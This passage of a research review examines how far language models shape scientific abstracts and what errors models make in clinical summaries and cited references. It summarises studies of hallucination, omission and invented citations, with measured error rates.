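The trend from before ChatGPT gives an estimate of *h*, the share of abstracts that would contain a given word without model assistance. The share of model-assisted abstracts that contain the word, *m*, is unknown but can't exceed 1. If *q* is the observed share of all abstracts containing the word, then the proportion that are model-assisted, *β*, is at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", and the expected share was 33%, so *β* was at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. This is higher than the simple difference of 17 points because it allows for model-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

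Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for a group of words so broad that nearly every model-assisted text would contain at least one of them. With such a group, *m* is close to 1, and the minimum is close to the true share. The table gives their estimates. The last two rows use random 255-word extracts, because a model is more likely to use one of these words in a longer section.

| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
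|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Extracts from Discussion sections | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Extracts from Methods sections | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |

The 89% is the share of papers with a trace of a model somewhere, which could be a corrected paragraph, not the share that models wrote. The 31% estimate for 2024 abstracts is more than twice the earlier lower bound, partly because of the new formula and partly because the papers differ. Evanko and Di Natale's detector, which works quite differently, flagged 23% of cancer abstracts from that year.

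The estimates depend on how people would have written without language models, which has to be projected from data from before ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and came within two points of the right answer, but they gave the simulation the true human frequencies, so the test didn't check the projection. By December 2025, the projection extended three years past the last data from before ChatGPT.

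Small errors in projecting human use of the chosen words affect the estimate most where people already used them often. In countries with a majority of native English speakers, 92% of papers contained at least one of the words in 2022 and 96% did in 2025. The researchers estimated from this that 37% had used a model. If human use of these words had grown by one percentage point more than projected, the estimate would fall to about 25%. The estimate for all other countries, 72%, is less sensitive to such errors because only 79% of their papers contained one of the words in 2022. Surveys offer some support for the high totals. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing.

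### Favoured words change

Early lists of suspicious words included "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm", according to *Delving Into PubMed Records*. Once such lists became known, writers could avoid the words. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several other words became much less frequent in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after researchers pointed them out in early 2024. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers would find odd, kept increasing.

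Geng and Trotta suggest that "delve" has become less common in published papers because authors now select or edit what the models produce. New models could also explain the drop. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4 Turbo in the first four months of 2024, and if either used "delve" less often, the count would have fallen without any effort by authors. Word counts in published papers can't separate the two explanations.

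Some well-known markers have become more common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked 80 terms in the full texts of articles in MDPI journals. "Underscores" and its related forms rose from 0.8% of articles in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025, and "enhance" rose by 37.2 percentage points to 65.3%. "Thus", "moreover" and "furthermore" became less common even though ChatGPT had named them as typical of language models, which suggests that a model's description of its own style is unreliable.

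These figures also show that a single word is weak evidence of language model use. If language models caused the whole increase, they account for about 96% of the articles that contained "underscores" in 2025 but only 57% of those that contained "enhance". The rest would have contained it anyway. Several such words together are stronger evidence, and *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that papers with one of them had become much more likely to contain others.

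### Style in real clinical notes

Unlike journal articles, most patients' records aren't public, so models have had far less opportunity to learn how clinicians write them. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), a professor of mental health nursing examined psychiatric records generated by Llama and Mistral models. The records had a suitable structure and mostly realistic patient stories. But some of the wording belonged in research papers, teaching materials or psychiatrists' reports to courts, and was unlikely to occur in a real record. Llama's records had more of this wording than Mistral's.

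*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* had physicians and language models document identical psychiatric cases, so differences between patients can't explain the results. The models' notes had more sentences, a less varied vocabulary and more repeated phrases than the physicians' notes. Liao's findings on vocabulary were similar, though they came from a different language and kind of text.

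Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) analysed 6,026 notes from everyday outpatient care at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared each clinician's notes from before and after the introduction of one of two AI scribes, Nuance DAX and Abridge. With either scribe, the history of present illness became longer and its perplexity fell, as Liao's results would suggest. But the sentences became longer and the distances between related words increased, whereas ChatGPT's continuations had mostly shorter distances than human text. Low perplexity has therefore been a more consistent sign of machine writing than sentence structure.

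The assessment and plan, where the clinician gives a diagnosis and decides on treatment, changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to its more structured, template-like form. A detector tuned to patient histories might therefore have few signals to use in the part of the note that matters most for treatment.

Length isn't a dependable sign either. In *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025), notes grew by about 559 characters, or 7%, after physicians started using a scribe, but in the emergency department in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes with a scribe were 690 characters shorter. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most sections were longer in the scribe's notes than in the doctors', but only the sections on signs and on the plan contained more substantive information. The scribe often failed to summarize the physical examination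 because the doctors hadn't described their findings aloud in enough detail.

Clinicians also change a draft's style before they sign it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final notes. In the passages that clinicians rewrote, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, and the size of the change depended on which company's scribe they used. In Liao's radiology reports, ChatGPT's text similarly had half as many modal verbs as the radiologists'. If a draft changes "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the next physician may stop looking for another cause, so restoring "probable" corrects the clinical meaning as well as the style. It also removes a feature that might have helped a reader or a detector recognize the draft.

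## Emergency department discharge summaries: what the models added and left out

Checking whether a clinical note is true requires comparing it with its source. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*.

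The researchers drew the visits at random from 202,059 emergency department visits between 2012 and 2023 that ended with the patient going home. For each visit, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613 each wrote a discharge summary from the emergency physician's note, which was typically about 800 words long. The temperature was 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely token at almost every step, so its answers vary little. The prompt ended with "Do not include any additional information not present in the note."

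Williams and colleagues wrote the prompt using a separate set of 100 visits, so they didn't tune it to the notes they tested. They excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more because GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,096 tokens for the note and summary together, so the most complicated visits may be missing.

Two emergency medicine residents independently checked ten parts of each summary, from the presenting complaint to the plan, and a senior physician settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve. They looked for omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies (statements that contradict the note). For example, a statement that a scan was normal is an inaccuracy if the note reports an abnormal scan, but a hallucination if the note doesn't mention a scan.

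| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| None of these | 33% | 10% |
| Median length | 235 words | 370 words |

GPT-4 made far fewer inaccurate statements than GPT-3.5 and hallucinated less. Some of that advantage may come from length, since GPT-3.5's summaries were 57% longer and had more room for mistakes, but length alone can't explain why more than three times as many of them contained inaccuracies. The three-point difference in omissions could easily be chance. GPT-4 left out no more than GPT-3.5, with about a third fewer words.

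### Where the errors were

The reviewers' comments on GPT-4's summaries add up to 122 errors: 10 inaccuracies, 48 hallucinations and 64 omissions.

Four of the ten inaccuracies were in the plan. In two summaries, GPT-4 reported an interim plan as the final one. One of these patients was waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice when the shift changed. The physicians later decided that the patient could safely go home, but the summary gave the earlier plan. An emergency note grows over several hours, so it can contain plans that later entries replace. Another summary reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. This bedside test of eye movements helps distinguish a stroke from an inner ear disorder in dizzy patients. GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with patients' past medical history, which was inaccurate in 10% of its summaries, compared with 1% of GPT-4's.

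Both models hallucinated mostly in the plan and in the section for other notable events, although GPT-4 did so 36% less often there. One of GPT-4's summaries listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the note didn't mention. Another listed a nitroglycerin spray that the patient never received.

Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of GPT-4's summaries and 18% of GPT-3.5's), followed by the history of the complaint (10% and 17%). GPT-4 left out a cut on a patient's left side, a heart murmur, a possible overdose of Tylenol, a known blood clot in the lung and a report of a suspicious injury.

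The reviewers initially agreed on 96% of their judgements about inaccuracies, 94% about hallucinations and 92% about omissions. Agreement this high is weak evidence of reliability, because most parts of most summaries had no error, and two people who seldom flag anything will nearly always agree. The published test statistic is consistent with 2,000 judgements for each kind of error (two models, 100 visits and ten parts). If so, the reviewers disagreed about omissions roughly 160 times across the two models, while the final list for GPT-4 contains only 64 omissions. The omission rate therefore depends a good deal on how they settled their disagreements. Williams and colleagues note that clinicians differ on what belongs in a summary, partly because of personal preference.

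### What counts as a hallucination

The 42% depends even more on a definition. The table sorts GPT-4's 48 hallucinations by what it added.

| What GPT-4 added | Number |
|---|---|
| A guess at text removed from the note to protect privacy | 15 |
| Follow-up with a specialist that nobody had arranged | 11 |
| Return precautions (symptoms that should bring the patient back) | 7 |
| Follow-up with the patient's primary care physician | 3 |
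| A plan to continue medications | 3 |
| Other follow-up instructions | 3 |
| Treatment in the emergency department | 3 |
| A symptom, a diagnosis or the cause of a symptom | 3 |

The largest group of additions filled gaps in the notes. UCSF had removed identifying details so that researchers could use the records, and this sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 filled one such gap with "headache". A hospital that used GPT-4 on its own records wouldn't have these gaps, so the test probably overstates how often the problem would occur in practice. But real notes also have blanks, such as an unfinished sentence or an empty template field, and GPT-4 might fill those too.

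The added follow-up advice was often appropriate for the patient's diagnosis, but the reviewers still counted it because their protocol required every statement to have a basis in the note. This rule matters because a discharge summary also records what happened. If it lists warning signs that nobody discussed with the patient, the record is wrong even though the advice may be sound.

When Williams and colleagues excluded the guesses at removed text, the follow-up instructions and the return precautions, the share of GPT-4's summaries without any error rose from 33% to 47%. It is unclear from their wording whether they also excluded the 11 specialist appointments, which are more serious than general advice. Either way, the share could not have exceeded 53%, because 47 of the 100 summaries had an omission. After the exclusion, only six of the summaries that still had errors had no omission.

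Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a more lenient rule in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, in which models rewrote the account of a hospital stay in plain language for the patient. Their protocol allowed general medical advice, such as taking medications as prescribed, even when the source didn't contain it. Under that rule, 13 of the 48 hallucinations in Williams's table (the return precautions, the plans to continue medications and the other instructions) would probably not be counted.

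Hegselmann and colleagues also found unsupported facts in summaries written by doctors. They don't consider most of these errors, because a doctor may know something that nobody wrote down or that appears elsewhere in the record. But a model that learns from such summaries may learn to add facts without having the doctor's knowledge. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 unsupported or false facts per summary when given five doctor-written examples, and 0.40 when the researchers had removed the unsupported facts from the examples. With 20 summaries per version, that difference could be due to chance. The effect was larger for the open-weight model Llama 2, whose average fell from 2.60 to 1.55 after training on 100 corrected examples.

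### How much harm the errors could do

An emergency physician rated each of GPT-4's errors in the UCSF study for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average score was 0.57, below the level for mild, temporary distress. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the errors, and it rests on one person's judgement.

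The average score is a poor guide to the rare errors that matter most. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Two of these were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated a code stroke, the hospital's alert for a suspected stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement, which can reveal acute glaucoma.

The most dangerous error in the study, which received the highest score, a 6, was GPT-4's statement that a patient with a migraine had vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The privacy software had removed the diagnosis from the note, and GPT-4 guessed at it. The exclusion that raises the error-free share to 47% therefore also removes this error. With the complete note, GPT-4 might well have got the diagnosis right.

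At the rate in this sample, a department that discharged 100 patients a day would have about three such errors to catch daily. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three errors, and the true figure could be anywhere from about one to nine a day.

### Physicians' own summaries

The 33% error-free share for GPT-4's summaries is hard to judge on its own, because physicians' summaries contain mistakes too. The April 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* acknowledged that the team hadn't compared GPT-4's summaries with physicians' summaries of the same visits.

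In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues at UCSF compared physicians' summaries with GPT-4 Turbo's for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from all the earlier notes. Two hospital physicians then checked both narratives against those notes, without being told which was which. The physicians' narratives had more abbreviations and more gaps left by the privacy software, so some reviewers may have guessed.

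| Average errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Physicians added unsupported content about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. Some of the physicians' additions were probably true, since a physician may know of a phone call or a late test result that isn't in the notes. Omissions account for about four fifths of the gap in total errors. The reviewers also found GPT-4 Turbo's summaries more concise and less comprehensive, which fits the error counts, but rated overall quality about the same (3.67 out of 5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.77 for the physicians).

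GPT-4 Turbo's errors were on average about as dangerous as the physicians' (1.35 and 1.34 on the same harm scale). But GPT-4 Turbo made more of them, and the reviewers gave its summaries as a whole a higher harm score, 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both scores are low. Six of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm.

GPT-4 looked better in a smaller test from Singapore. In *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, Tung, Gill and colleagues (2024) invented the records of five urology patients being discharged from a specialist clinic to their family doctors. GPT-4 wrote one letter per patient and junior clinicians wrote two. The researchers found no hallucinations or grammatical errors in GPT-4's letters. The clinicians' letters had no factual errors either, but averaged 1.7 grammatical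 errors each.

Five letters are too few to show that GPT-4 is safe for this task. Even if it hallucinated in one letter out of four, all five would be free of hallucinations about 24% of the time. The records, which clinicians wrote for the study, were also short and tidy, without the superseded plans and gaps that caused problems in San Francisco.

Five senior family doctors rated the letters without knowing that a model had written any of them. They scored GPT-4's letters higher than the clinicians' for information (4.32 against 3.70 out of 5), perhaps because GPT-4's were longer, averaging 276 words against 155. None of the other five ratings differed significantly. Tung and colleagues considered GPT-4's follow-up advice on secondary problems a strength, such as yearly scans for a patient with an unexpected lesion on the pancreas. Under the rules of the UCSF emergency study, that advice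 would be a hallucination unless it was already in the patient's record.

Two other comparisons of models with physicians had different results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than a model's for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays until the summaries met a quality standard. On average, they edited 31.5% of a model's text and 44.8% of a physician's. The amount of editing is an indirect measure of accuracy, since cutting repetition counts as much as correcting a diagnosis.

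### Errors per sentence and errors per document

Some of the lowest error rates for GPT-4 come from a study that calculated them per sentence. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They used gpt-4-32k-0613, a variant of the June 2023 version that accepts longer input, and tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note on a platform called CREOLA, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

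The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in GPT-4's notes, or 1.47%. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, an average of 3.8 per note. The published omission rate, 3.45%, is a share of all 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. This keeps the rate low, because much of a consultation consists of greetings, repetition and half-finished sentences that nobody would put in a note.

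The share of documents with an error is much larger than the share of sentences. If each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, then the share of documents with at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of sentences. For *p* = 0.0147 and a note of 30 sentences, this gives 36%. The same calculation for omissions, with an average transcript of 110 sentences, suggests that 98% of notes would leave out something relevant.

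Errors aren't independent, and if they cluster, they affect fewer documents. The 191 hallucinations would affect 42% of the 450 notes if no note had more than one, but only about 11% if they came in groups of four. They clustered at least by set-up. In one set-up, GPT-4 first split the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, which was supposed to improve accuracy. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Another set-up, with detailed style rules and a fixed output format, produced only 3. Both used the same model, so the 1.47% rate is an average over very different ways of using it.

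The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations were more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. The notes still contained more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), because omissions were much more common overall.

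Asgari and colleagues also report that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. This comparison favours GPT-4 because the researchers refined their prompts on the same small set of transcripts they used to score the results. Every member of the team worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. In the study's own, fairer comparison, clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts hallucinated slightly more than GPT-4 and omitted less, much as the physicians did in the UCSF hospital study.

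Converting the results to errors per document removes one obstacle to comparing studies.

| Study | Source text | Hallucinations per document | Omissions per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | All notes from a hospital stay | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| Hegselmann and colleagues (no examples in the prompt) | A written account of a hospital stay | 0.45 | 0.82 |
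| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript of a mock consultation | 0.42 | 3.8 |

Three of the four hallucination figures are almost the same, largely by coincidence. Williams's 0.48 includes guesses at removed text, which can't occur with a transcript. Hegselmann's 0.45 excludes general advice but includes statements that contradict the source, which Williams and colleagues counted separately. The UCSF hospital study's figure may be lower partly because the narrative covers the patient's history and treatment, whereas most of GPT-4's hallucinations in the emergency study concerned what should happen after discharge.

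The omission figures differ more because they depend on what each team expected a summary to contain and how it counted omissions. If a patient describes a symptom in three sentences and the note doesn't mention it, this can count as three omissions under Asgari's method but one under Williams's. A higher omission figure in one study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its summaries left out more. Comparisons within a study, such as GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 or a model against physicians, are more reliable because the same people apply the same rules to both.

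### Newer models and summaries in routine use

A comparison with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, also took place in the UCSF emergency department. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested it on the one-sentence summary of background and complaint that opens an emergency physician's note. In early trials, GPT-4o often described events from a previous hospital stay as if they belonged to the current visit. To correct this, the researchers showed it three examples from similar patients.

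Emergency physicians rated GPT-4o's sentences higher than the treating physicians' for accuracy (4.18 out of 5, against 3.40) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). They preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the physician's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy scores may also be unfair to the treating physicians. GPT-4o had only the notes from the patient's earlier stay, while the physician had usually just spoken to the patient. The raters checked both sentences against those notes, so they could have mistaken a correct detail from the conversation for an invented one.

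A Dutch academic hospital tested an AI summary tool built into its record system on 292 hospital stays in April 2025. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians who didn't know who or what had written each summary found the tool's summaries as correct as the physicians', but more concise and less complete. Each summary had two reviewers, who both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's. They rejected nine of the tool's summaries, or 3.1%.

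Researchers were still testing GPT-4 in 2026. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, used gpt-4-1106 at a group of London hospitals. Resident physicians would have signed eight of nine test summaries, five of them only after minor changes, and judged the clinical summary accurate in seven. These residents had helped write the prompt. The standard content filter also blocked some patients' notes because it classified their language as violent.

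*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 comments from ten physicians who used AI summaries in everyday work, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as severe when it was moderate, which could lead a physician towards the wrong treatment. The study calls this a hallucination, but Williams and colleagues would have called it an inaccuracy because the correct grade was in the record. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) lists another study with a similar pattern, in which 50 AI-assisted notes had six omissions and one invention, an account of procedures that never took place.

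The most detailed figures from routine use come from a ten-week trial at a Stanford hospital unit in 2025, described in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Every morning, a tool running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent physicians draft summaries for their patients. The physicians used the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

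The 2% hallucination rate isn't comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because the Stanford physicians filled in a feedback form during their working day, whereas the UCSF reviewers searched ten parts of every summary for three kinds of error. The Stanford records also had no text removed, and a physician who had treated the patient might not notice that a true statement or routine advice had no basis in the notes. The Stanford sample also leans towards good drafts, since physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't.

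The physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed that it saved at most three. Stanford University says the physicians overestimated the savings because correcting a draft feels easier than writing one.

They judged that 88 of the 100 drafts could not have caused harm even if left uncorrected, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Everything the draft stated was true, but the next doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft had posed no risk.

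## Invented references in medical answers

Anyone with internet access can check a reference in a minute or two, whereas reviewers needed the patients' notes to find the errors in GPT-4's discharge summaries. Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, combined the results of six early studies, most of them medical, and found that 51% of 732 references were to works that don't exist.

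### How a model puts a reference together

A model without retrieval writes a reference as it writes any other text, one likely token after another, without consulting a list of articles. It may produce a surname common in the field, a suitable title and a well-known journal, but the reference is correct only if all of its parts come from the same article. If a model got each of seven parts right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, 21% of its references would be entirely correct.

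Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing research. When asked for articles on a method of ranking customers, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article that doesn't exist. Two of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal came from different real publications. The rest of the title and the page numbers matched nothing.

Niimi then had GPT-4.1 list 100 computer science papers without web access. Fifteen references were correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described no real paper. References to more frequently cited papers were more accurate, probably because their details appeared more often in the training data. GPT-4.1 reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word. It did best on titles and first authors and worse on volume and page numbers, which can't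 be guessed from the topic. Few clinical papers attract 1,200 citations, so a model has to guess at least some of the details for most of them.

### How researchers check a reference

To check a reference, researchers usually start by searching for its title in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature, and in Google Scholar. If the article exists, they compare its authors, journal, year, volume and pages with those in the reference.

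Many references also have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's web page, and a PubMed number (PMID). A working code doesn't prove that a reference is real, because the code may belong to another article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 invented references on mental health, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

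A wrong DOI doesn't prove that an article is invented. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* reports wrong DOIs in 54% of references but wrong titles in only 0.3%, and the 0.3% can only refer to articles that exist. Searching for the title is therefore the most important check. Even when every detail is right, someone has to read the article to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

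### Thirty short papers by GPT-3.5

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 on 12 April 2023 to write 30 short papers for a general audience. Each covered prevention, recent advances or healthcare disparities in one of ten fields, such as cardiology. They told it to cite at least three references from Medline, the main part of PubMed, in each paper and to give a PubMed number for each reference.

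Two researchers with experience of systematic reviews looked up all 115 references. They found that 54 (47%) were fabricated, 53 (46%) were real but inaccurate, and 8 (7%) were real and accurate. In one paper, the reference to an article by Telfer and colleagues had the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed number. A reader could still have found that article by its title, but the same paper's references to Chen and to Kwon did not lead to any article.

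The PubMed number was wrong in 93% of references, the same share that were fabricated or inaccurate, so the requirement to give that number explains much of why only 7% counted as accurate. The volume was wrong in 64% of references, or about 74. If those include all 54 fabricated references, which fits the other published figures, only about 20 of the 61 real ones had the wrong volume. Without the PubMed numbers, up to 41 of the 115 references might have counted as accurate instead of 8. The 47% fabrication rate doesn't depend on the PubMed numbers in this way, although a prompt that didn't insist on three references might have produced fewer fabricated references.

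The topic made a large difference. GPT-3.5 fabricated 66% of the references on healthcare disparities, compared with 36% on prevention and 34% on recent advances. The rates by field ranged from 1 in 10 for immunology to 9 in 12 for pulmonology, but each field had only three papers, so one bad paper could shift its rate a lot. *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research* found that only 13 of 86 journal references were fabricated. A single fabrication rate for ChatGPT is therefore not very informative without the topic and the prompt.

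Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't check the text of the papers. A model can state a well-known fact correctly and cite an invented article for it, so the 47% isn't an error rate for the medical advice.

### Finding the trials in eleven systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies that meet a set of criteria, so its reference list can serve as an answer key. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) used 11 reviews of randomized trials on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons that stabilize the shoulder. The reviews all dated from 2020, before the GPT models' knowledge cutoff. The researchers gave each chatbot the reviewers' criteria and asked for matching trials.

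The researchers tested the July 2023 website versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (listed as gpt-4-32k-0314), along with Google's Bard, which ran on PaLM 2. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of three details were wrong: the title, the first author and the year. Precision here is the share of a chatbot's references that the original review had included. Recall is the share of the reviews' 109 trials that the chatbot found.

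| Model | References given | Hallucinated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 39.6% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 28.6% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| Bard | 104 | 91.3% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports a highly significant difference in hallucination rates among all three models, but Bard accounts for most of it. Comparing only the two GPT models gives a *p* value of about 0.06, so GPT-4's advantage could be due to chance. Bard produced series of similar titles. In one list, four of five began with the same words about tranexamic acid (a drug that reduces bleeding) in keyhole surgery, and Bard attributed them to the journal *Arthroscopy*.

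Even GPT-4 missed about six trials in seven. Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without a required minimum number of papers and kept whichever version returned more. That choice may have raised recall, but it may also have led the models to invent more references.

Invented references explain only part of GPT-4's low precision. Of its 119 references, 85 were real, but only 16 of those were in the reviews. The prompt asked for randomized trials and excluded systematic reviews, but only 42 of the 85 real articles were randomized studies, and 19 were systematic reviews.

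A reference can pass every check of title, author and number and still not support the sentence that cites it. For example, a physician might write that a randomized trial found injections better than exercise for shoulder pain, and cite an article that GPT-4 suggested. The article exists and reports better results after injections than after exercise, but it wasn't a randomized trial. Its patients chose their own treatment, and those who chose injections had milder injuries to begin with.

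### What newer models and retrieval changed

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten newer models without retrieval in four subjects and collected 69,557 references. An automatic check against three databases classed 39.4% of the biomedical references as hallucinated, almost the same as Chelli's figure for GPT-3.5. But the check also rejected near matches to real publications, and when Naser had another model look up 75 of these on the web, 71 were real. The table shows how much the rates fall when near matches count as real.

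| Model (all four subjects) | Hallucinated, strict check | Hallucinated, near matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini on both measures, though by much less on the more lenient one. It also gave fewer than half as many references, so some of its improvement may come from leaving out doubtful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 on both measures. All four are small, cheap models, and their developers' larger models may do better.

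Invented references are still a problem on obscure topics. In the mental health study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance.

Retrieval deals with the cause more directly, because the software can copy a reference from a database record instead of generating it. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) tested chatbots on hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. The researchers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. GPT-4o invented 5 of its 33 references, and DeepSeek invented 13 of 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40, but only 3 were fully verifiable. Another 34 mentioned guidelines too vaguely for anyone to look up, which can keep the invention rate low.

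*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) similarly found that every chatbot except OpenEvidence returned some invented references. OpenEvidence hasn't disclosed its sources, but the study suggests that it may use the search functions of existing medical collections. Web access alone may not prevent invented references. In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024), Bing's chatbot, which could search the web, scored about as badly as GPT-3.5, while SciSpace and Elicit, which were built for searching research papers, scored best.

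### Five chatbots under pressure

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) 50 health questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026. *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the researchers also asked for ten scientific references for the closed questions, which mostly had one correct answer.

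The reference lists had a median completeness score of 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list for any question. Missing details of real articles also lowered the score, so a median of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented.

The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. Half of the answers were problematic, but BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* acknowledges that this design may have overstated how often chatbots give such answers. It may have affected the references too. If a question asks for evidence for a treatment that doesn't work, few sound studies exist to cite, so a chatbot that must supply ten references has to stretch the evidence or invent references. The audit therefore probably overstates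 how badly chatbots cite when they answer ordinary questions.

### Invented references in published papers

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, measured how many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors into published papers. They examined 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their software compared 97.1 million references with the records for their PubMed numbers. A language model then screened out mismatches with harmless causes, such as shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the rest.

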